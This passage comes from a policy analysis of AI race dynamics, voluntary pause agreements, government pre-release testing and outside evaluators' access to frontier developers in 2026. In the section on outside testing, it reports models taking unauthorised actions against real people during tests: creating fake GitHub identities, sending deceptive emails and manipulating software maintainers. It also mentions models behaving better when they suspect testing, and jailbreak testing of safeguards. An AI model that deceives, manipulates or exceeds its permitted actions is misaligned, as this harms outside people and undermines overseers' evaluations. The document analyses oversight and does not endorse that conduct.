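The larger the group, the harder it is for a company to be confident that all the others will keep the agreement. The Accord has six signatories, so each must consider five others. If a single racer is enough to spoil the agreement, and A thinks each of the five is 90% likely to keep it, the chance that all five do is only 59% (assuming they decide independently). To be confident enough in the group, A would have to be about 92% sure of each.

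### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. They believed many of these companies would prefer to keep risks closer to the level that is best for society. They used a table like the one above, with letters instead of numbers, to derive five factors that make cooperation more likely.

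| Factor | What changes in the worked example | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A raises its estimate of q | Openness about plans and practices |
| Shared upside | Both pacing is worth more than 6 | Joint projects that benefit everyone |
| Low exposure | A lone pacer gets more than 1 | Customers who pay extra for safer products |
| Low advantage | A lone racer gets less | Fines and liability for harm |
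| Shared downside | Both racing is worth less than 3 | A common understanding of the dangers |

Small changes in payoffs can greatly change how much confidence an agreement requires. In the accident version, raising the payoff for pacing alone from 1 to 2 lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to one-half. Lowering the payoff for both racing from 3 to 2 has the same effect. A company that sees its rival's trust grow also has more reason to trust the rival in return. Distrust spreads in the same way, which is why Askell and colleagues thought a little forgiveness could be useful, so that one misread action need not end an agreement.

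Their analysis depends on the first company gaining a real advantage. They acknowledged that this advantage may be weak, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also treated cooperation as all or nothing, but a company can spend somewhat less on safety than it promised, or fall short without meaning to. Its rivals may then not know when to respond, because there is no clear line between keeping and breaking an agreement.

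Askell and colleagues compare AI companies with drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early but do not generally compete by skimping on safety. They suggest the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. Pledges between drug companies did not produce this restraint, so the comparison bears directly on whether a pledge can replace a law.

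### When fear of disaster is enough

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how much each of two states competing to build superintelligence would have to fear an accident before it preferred to pause. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost everything of economic value. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. The others are mainly philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium.

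Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely, and it can be greater than 1.
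- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

A state matches a rival's pause if C, the harm from a catastrophe, is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1. Here W is the value of winning, s is the safety level of a racer (0.85), L is the state's chance of losing when both pause, and B is (1 − s)/σ, the boost in speed from racing. For two equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and the threshold is about 1.6. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, which they call Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to, as in the accident version of the worked example. Above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever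 the other does.

A fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. The laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard has less to lose by taking the risk, so it must fear a catastrophe much more than the leader does before it will pause.

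A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value, the threshold for equal rivals falls from 1.6 to 0.8. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". That remark describes the opposite extreme, where the winner takes everything and the race is hardest to stop.

The model leaves out much that matters between companies. It has only two players, who choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would make a pause less stable. A company also has less to lose than a state. It cannot lose more than it owns, so, as Askell and colleagues noted, it may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than it could pay. But a government can punish companies in its own territory, while states have no such authority above them.

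*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a competing model of why people who fear a catastrophe may still race. In it, each developer believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's. The advantage of building advanced AI first is then πV − I + D(π − π′), where V is the value of the prize, I is the investment, D is the damage from a catastrophe, and π and π′ are the developer's estimates of its own and its rival's chances of a safe result. If it puts those chances at 90% and 80%, every 10 units of possible damage add 1 unit to the advantage of building first.

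Greater fear therefore leads to a pause in Roussel's model and to a faster race in this one, because the models differ in what the developer expects its rival to do if it stops. More fear strengthens the case for stopping if the developer expects its rival to stop too, but it makes a self-confident developer keener to finish first if it expects the rival to carry on. Amodei's essays contain both lines of thought. He wants to slow down because of the danger, but also says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

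### Why training limits are harder to verify than release limits

A company that breaks a promise not to release a model will almost certainly be found out, because customers can use the model and rivals can test it within hours. In the free-rider version of the worked example, a penalty only slightly above 2 would then be enough to deter the company.

Training takes place inside data centres that also do ordinary work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The public policy specialist Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, observes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A breach is also difficult to define, because a company can make a model more capable by refining it later or by spending more compute on each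 answer. A limit on the speed of improvement would be even harder to verify. Amodei takes as his precedent the American and Soviet arms agreements, which capped missiles that satellites could count, but no instrument measures from a distance how quickly AI is improving itself.

Sinha's other comparison is with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. It left out underground tests, which they could not detect from a distance. AI companies could follow the same principle and start with limits on release. But such limits would miss much of the danger, including research prototypes like the one mainly responsible for the July break-in. A company could also keep its promise while using an unreleased model to speed up its own research and increase its lead.

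Verifying a limit on training therefore requires people or instruments inside the company. Amodei called embedded evaluators, who have continuing, employee-like access, the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sinha replies that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators, pays them and keeps some power to redact what they publish. That weakness matters more for a joint agreement than for a company's own policy, because each company's evaluators must convince its rivals. Anthropic's evaluators, for example, must convince OpenAI, which has good reason to suspect that they missed something. Evaluators also cannot inspect a company that does not let them in.

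### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement can fail even when its members trust each other completely. In the accident version of the worked example, this could happen if a third developer stayed outside the agreement and raced. If its racing lowered the value of joint restraint from 6 to 4 for each member, while a member that raced to keep up with it still got 5, both members would race even though neither had deceived the other.

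The outsider might be an established company that declined to sign or a new one founded later. Frontier training is too expensive for most newcomers, but if the leaders hold back, the few who can afford it have more time to catch up. Catching up also becomes cheaper as algorithms improve and developers copy stronger models. Developers of open-weight models pose a further problem because anyone can download and modify their models, and no later agreement can recall what they have published.

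American companies and officials mention foreign developers most often as the ones who would stay outside an agreement. Axios reports fears that a slowdown in the United States alone would let China take the lead, whose open-weight models are catching up. Neither government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development, according to Alberto.

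Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. This would make a Chinese developer less likely to overtake an American one during a pause, but it would not make the Chinese developer want to pause. In Roussel's model, a wider gap means the laggard needs a higher level of fear before it stops, as in the example of Subversion above.

A pause can still be useful when some companies stay outside it, because the leaders lose their position only if it lasts long enough for someone else to catch up. The blogger thezvi considers the American lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and a delay of six weeks or even three months probably falls within it. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. A voluntary agreement among American companies would be hard to sustain that long unless the outsiders joined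 or were much further behind than many in Washington believe.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence, concludes that peacefully stopping a race between companies would require a national government to intervene, and that stopping one between countries would require unprecedented international coordination. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* includes a passage in which Amodei takes a similar view about companies. He considers regulation the most effective way to slow frontier AI development in the United States because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Unlike a pledge, a law can bind domestic companies that don't want to join, but the magazine objects that such rules would crush new entrants.

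### Can voluntary restraint last?

Companies face the same rivals repeatedly, which gives them a reason to cooperate that they would not have in a single round. Suppose A and B play the free-rider version repeatedly, and each races permanently once it catches the other racing. A company that races first gains 2 points in that round but loses 3 in every later round, because it gets 3 instead of 6. Pacing is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is always at least 40%. If a breach takes two rounds to detect, the chance must be at least 63%.

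Economists have proved general results of this kind. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on coordination failures, Dasdan (2025) notes that the results require patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe, and doubts that AI development meets these conditions. Secret training makes actions hard to observe, as described above. The acceleration that led Amodei to call for restraint also makes restraint harder to sustain, because it weakens the expectation of another round. If a company believes that AI will soon build better AI, it may think that whoever leads next year will lead permanently. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single choice.

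Voluntary agreements benefit from the small number of leading companies. Alberto regards Anthropic and OpenAI as dominant at the frontier, and two companies can watch each other more easily than 20 can. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI promised the same almost immediately. Companies have found it harder to agree to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk's support consisted of three words, "Dario is right", and that neither he nor Altman endorsed the full plan. A deal to slow down might also break competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the law can treat an agreement between rivals to slow innovation as an illegal restriction of output.

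Amodei puts more faith in reputation. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers, and its rivals copy those practices to compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. The quick spread of embedded evaluators fits this account. But evaluators are a much smaller burden on a company than a long delay, and Anthropic's own history shows that a company can withstand damage to its reputation. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and drew wide criticism, but it still had a record-breaking stock market debut in November.

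Investors are usually the main reason to expect a company to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the present danger on a contest for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic called for a slower pace while it was winning. A leader has an obvious interest in a slowdown that keeps it ahead. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 10% on the day it announced a delay to its next training run, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay, and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

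Customers can punish a company whose model fails them, but they have much less reason to do so when the model harms someone else. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's paying customers. Customers also cannot easily judge whether a complex model is safe, as Askell and colleagues pointed out.

Liability covers some of this gap because injured parties can sue, and insurers could then charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. This works best for accidents that are common enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to pay for. Sinha doubts that anyone could insure against the 15% risk of catastrophe in Roussel's model, a figure that comes from surveys of expert opinion rather than past losses. OpenAI and Anthropic cited security and safety, not the price of insurance, as reasons for their delays in 2026.

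Staff probably have more influence than customers or insurers. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, who know what happens inside the company and can leave or speak out. Altman said OpenAI had helped word the employees' July appeal. But the employees addressed it to the government and did not promise to stop work if their own company raced, so they too seem to have thought pressure from within would not be enough.

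Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid stricter laws, but only if they believe those laws will otherwise come. The threat from Washington was erratic in 2026. The government blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, but after Amodei's essay in September the president called fear of AI a "hoax". According to Askell and colleagues, the nuclear industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can back it up with sanctions.

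### Anthropic's offer to pause

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It wrote that if reliable means of verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. These conditions are demanding, because several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same circumstances and be able to check one another. Someone would also have to define what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic left those points open and promised research and discussions on them.

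Anthropic's offer to pause alongside a rival it could verify implies that it is in the accident version of the game, where trust and verification are enough. But according to the same document, the incentive to cheat quietly is "enormous", because whoever carries on could inherit the lead. This describes the free-rider version, in which a company might make the same offer and then race once its rivals had stopped. Verification would still help if the others discovered the breach and resumed before the cheat had gained a lasting lead.

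Amodei's essay of November 30 seems to conflict with the June offer. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi takes the first reason to refer to an American pause that China does not join, which would be consistent with the June offer. The other two reasons would apply even if every country paused. A rival would reasonably want to know whether the offer still stands before relying on it.

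Nobody has met Anthropic's conditions for joining a verified pause, so its willingness to join one remains untested. In June it argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, because it would mainly change who was in front. In November it still delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, without its conditions being met. In the terms of the worked example, a leading company loses so little by being the lone pacer for a few weeks that it may choose to do so without any agreement. The loss grows with every further month in which its rivals keep training, and Anthropic has not offered to be the lone pacer for the year or two that Amodei thinks would do the most good.

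## Can voluntary testing before release decide which models come out?

Developers could not rely on one another's promises to pause unless somebody could check them. The companies already allow one kind of check, pre-deployment testing, in which outside evaluators examine a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Anthropic's Fable 5 went through such testing in 2026. The company then began selling it, and the US government forced it off the market.

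In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), several private organisations and its own staff to attack Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the testers together spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks. They looked above all for a universal jailbreak, which would bypass the safeguards very broadly and open up a wide range of cyber abilities, but none of them found one. Anthropic judged the safeguards substantially more effective than those of any earlier model and launched Fable.

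Anthropic arranged the tests, received the results and decided on the release. Its figure of thousands of hours combines testing by outsiders and by its own teams, so it doesn't show how long the government or AISI had. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which work only in particular circumstances, because it suspects that no developer can yet prevent them all. It planned to catch these through monitoring, and began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help. No law or public standard set a pass mark, so Anthropic judged for itself whether this was safe enough.

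### What the government's testers receive

The US government's main tester is CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That brought the total to five companies, not including Meta.

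Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to write an attack program, so the tester learns little about whether it could write one, and anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government can take part, so the testers can draw on knowledge that a private evaluator lacks.

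By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This shows that companies do hand over their models, but it is much weaker evidence that testing affects releases, because NIST named none of the models and gave no results. A model may remain unreleased because CAISI found something alarming or because its developer had not finished it. NIST did say that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", which probably means that CAISI tells a developer about a weakness and the developer decides whether to fix it. That could be very useful, since a company rarely wants to launch a model with a known flaw, but outsiders cannot tell how often it happens because a quiet repair would leave no public trace.

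CAISI's position is also insecure. It has no permanent legal standing, and Tom's Hardware reports that draft legislation to give it one had not passed by May. Its previous director, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic. At the time, the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. CAISI will find it hard to convince companies or the public that its findings are free of politics, because the White House can reshape it so easily.

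### The order of June 2

In the spring of 2026 the administration considered going further. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", which can't be sold until the FDA approves it.

President Trump withdrew a first draft of an executive order hours before a planned signing in May, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Neither that draft nor the final version made testing mandatory, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), but the final version cut the maximum government review period from 90 days to 30.

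The order that Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with several steps:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of how well a model can attack computer systems, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
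3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step for developers is optional. The order also bars interpreting this part as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

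Keeping benchmarks secret prevents companies from training their models to do well on the test questions, but it also makes it harder for a developer to predict whether its next model will count as covered. The agencies may share their assessments when they think it appropriate.

The 30 days are a maximum, with no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the longest access outside evaluators had already obtained from some companies. The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

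The process leaves out some dangers. Its threshold is based on cyber abilities, so a model that is very good at helping someone make a biological weapon could still fall below it, although CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under separate agreements. The access period leads up to a release, so the process doesn't clearly cover a prototype that a company never means to release, like the one behind the July break-in.

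The Just Security commentator, who works for an advocate of drug-style approval, argues that the administration built most of what a mandatory system would need, then chose not to require anyone to take part. The commentator also argues that cyber abilities suit a legal threshold because a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to. This argument is persuasive for abilities but less so for safeguards, where somebody has to judge how many jailbreaks, and of what kind, are too many. The government and Anthropic clashed over that question ten days after the order.

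### How the government took Fable off the market

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order against foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, the order was an "is-informed letter" signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department uses such letters to require one company to get a licence for particular exports, without writing a rule for the whole industry. This one covered exports, re-exports and transfers within the country. It did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, who lost access only because the company shut the models off for everyone.

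According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Officials described the method only verbally, as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

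This account comes from the company that lost its product, which had every reason to make the flaw look small. But the two sides may not have disagreed about the facts. Testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak, and someone later found what appeared to be a narrow one. Anthropic had decided before the launch that narrow jailbreaks were tolerable, and the government apparently decided afterwards that this one was not.

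Mayer Brown reported on June 30 that the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. The department ended the directive altogether the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days.

### Rules that most developers could not read

The process ordered in June took shape at a White House meeting on August 4, attended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the participants agreed to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the administration does not plan to publish. The available information about the framework comes from press reports and unnamed sources.

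The framework reportedly applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the last two conditions had no clear definition. Developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release, and officials want it as close to ready for launch as possible. A mixed group of officials reviews the model, which stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The company's employees reportedly face limits on using it.

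The limit on employees is the most interesting of these terms, because rules about releases normally don't cover a company's internal use of a model. If it works as reported, the limit would cover some of that use for up to a month. But the requested review comes when a model is nearly ready for launch. By then the company has already spent its money and set a date, so a serious finding is expensive to act on.

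Smaller developers and those that publish their weights complained that they could not see the rules, including the thresholds and the list of trusted partners. Some did not know whether they could submit a model at all. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, which spares their developers a review and may help some of them catch up with the leaders. But some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The framework also appears to miss the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

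The complaint is strong even though participation is voluntary. A start-up cannot prepare for a standard it cannot read, while companies with access to it can design their next model with it in mind. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since publishing them would help companies train for the test and might help attackers. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the procedure for submitting one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

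### Is the testing still voluntary?

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the June order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, went further in August and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". On paper, both the order and the framework let a developer refuse, but it is unclear what would happen to one that did.

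The Fable case shows that pre-release testing did not protect Anthropic afterwards. The company let the government test the model before launch and still lost it, so the case is not evidence that the government punishes refusal. The June 2 order did not promise any protection. It states that it leaves departments' existing legal powers untouched, and these include the Commerce Department's power over exports. The refusal to create licensing therefore ruled out one means of compulsion but left the government able to use export controls.

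A large American developer thinking of refusing a test has to consider that it might lose its foreign customers and the use of its foreign staff overnight, through a letter that need not include a reason. It might also fall out with the government over something unrelated to safety testing. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the declaration "Orwellian", as Tom's Hardware recounts. For such a company, cooperating with tests is voluntary in roughly the way that staying on good terms with a powerful customer is.

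The pressure is much weaker on other companies. An American export order cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights, and a reckless newcomer may not care about Washington's goodwill. So the arrangement puts the most pressure on the large companies, which were mostly willing to be tested anyway. That pressure is also unpredictable, whereas under a licensing law a company would at least know what it had to do to keep its product on sale.

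### What outsiders can find

Voluntary testing has done best at finding dangers. Testers who find one may not be free to report it, and even if they do report it, they may not be able to stop the release.

In July 2026 AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate maintainers of real software projects. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards, and it said the actions came from a few connected behaviours. A milder test would probably have missed this conduct, but this one let it reach real people, and AISI began building stricter network controls and live monitoring. Mythos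 5 had been on the market since at least June, so the finding came too late to affect its launch.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. A rival has the necessary expertise and no reason to be lenient. But these models were already public, and a company will be far more reluctant to show a competitor a model it has not yet released.

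Embedded evaluators can examine a company more deeply because they work inside it over a long period. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

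| Level | What the evaluator can examine | Who controls publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined subject | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public | None named |
| Third | Nearly what an employee can | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

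A separate METR project, which began before Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, shows what such access can reveal. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, and internal surveys and forecasts. They also held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

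Tests of released models would have been a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their scores made it untenable to argue that the pace had hardly changed. Someone who saw only the public models could still have argued that, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

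The project also shows that an evaluator's conclusions depend on how much detail it receives. METR changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic's progress, each time because it had received fuller information. An evaluator who left after a week would have settled on one of the earlier views. Even with this access, METR's interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items.

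Some problems would remain even if testers had perfect access. Models often suspect they are being tested and may behave better as a result, which weakens compulsory tests as much as voluntary ones. Testing methods are also immature. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warns that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

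### What they can report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that evidence had been removed and how far its findings depended on it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

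Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the causes of the speed-up commercially sensitive and said that revealing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious argument against publishing them, since helping others accelerate is unlikely to make AI safer, but it does not explain why no official body should see the full text. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

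Much of the companies' secrecy probably depends on what the information is about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. How a company trains its models so quickly is a more valuable secret than how it monitors them. If secrecy does depend on the subject, outsiders will find it hardest to publish evidence about the pace of development, which a joint slowdown would need to verify.

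METR's second November publication compared what Anthropic had told the public with what the company knew. Anthropic's August risk report said the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said the company might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, which is too close to two for such estimates to reliably tell the difference.

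The factor of two mattered because it is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's review is the best evidence that voluntary access can correct a company's public account. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though the timing alone does not prove that the review prompted this.

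METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey (METR, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which makes such criticism easier. But it does accept access to the companies' models and free use of them, and it needs the companies' permission to return. The public did not see METR's verdict on the July 15 models until nearly four months later, after Anthropic had finished training at least two more.

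Evaluators also depend on the company's employees, who know where to look. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

Korbak says OpenAI verbally gave the reason for the firing as how Korbak had communicated with METR, but didn't say what was wrong with it. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real cause was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni reported being told that the problem was too much contact with outside safety organisations, took this to mean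 leaking company secrets, and denied doing so. In their joint letter, the researchers say Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang thought that other employees would now be afraid to work closely with outside groups.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company's October 9 note, in which OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them. OpenAI gave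 no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

Public information doesn't show which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets. But an employee who has seen colleagues fired, and cannot find out what they did wrong, has good reason to tell evaluators less. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help somewhat, but an employee's protection would still depend on the employer keeping its word.

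### Who can stop a release

None of these testers can stop a release, and neither can the auditors that companies are to hire under the Accord. CAISI can suggest improvements, AISI can publish what it finds, and METR can publish what Anthropic does not redact. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on risks and incidents.

Evaluators may still influence a decision, because a developer's lawyers would know how terrible it would look if the company ignored a clear warning from CAISI and the model then caused harm. Evaluators have the most influence when the danger is obvious and cheap to fix, and the least when the evidence is uncertain and a launch is worth billions, because the developer can then find a reasonable argument for going ahead.

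The releases that stopped in 2026 stopped for reasons other than voluntary testing. OpenAI held Astra back under its own policy, and Anthropic paused new releases on its own initiative. The Commerce Department used its export powers to take Fable off the market after the model was already in general use, and it published no test result to justify the decision. Anthropic objected to how the government used its power, but it wants the authorities to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bills for compulsory testing would try to create such a process.

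## Can sharing computing power make limits on some developers fair?

Safety limits tend to hurt small developers most. A start-up with one model and nine months of cash may not survive a 60-day review that a frontier developer can wait out. One possible remedy is to compensate developers who accept a limit with shared compute, a shared model or free testing. Supporters hope this would also weaken the motive to race, since a developer that lost the race would still have compute or a model to build with.

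In the free-rider version of the earlier two-developer example, racing earned 2 points more than pacing. To offset that, access to the pool must be worth at least 2 points (more if a racing company might not get caught), and a company that races must lose access. A pool open to everyone would add the same amount to both choices, leaving the incentive to race unchanged. Expulsion from the pool would serve as a penalty, which voluntary agreements usually lack.

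The leading companies have mostly proposed restraining everyone at once instead. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI calls for shared standards so that cautious companies are not left behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports OpenAI's statement that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A common limit means the leaders don't need compensation, but it also keeps companies in their current order, which hurts a company that hoped to catch up more than one in front.

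### What developers could share

"Sharing compute" can mean several different bargains, and each offsets a different cost.

| Arrangement | What a limited developer receives | What it can make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Pool for safety research | Chip time to study how models behave and how to control them | The cost of the research, but no lost product |
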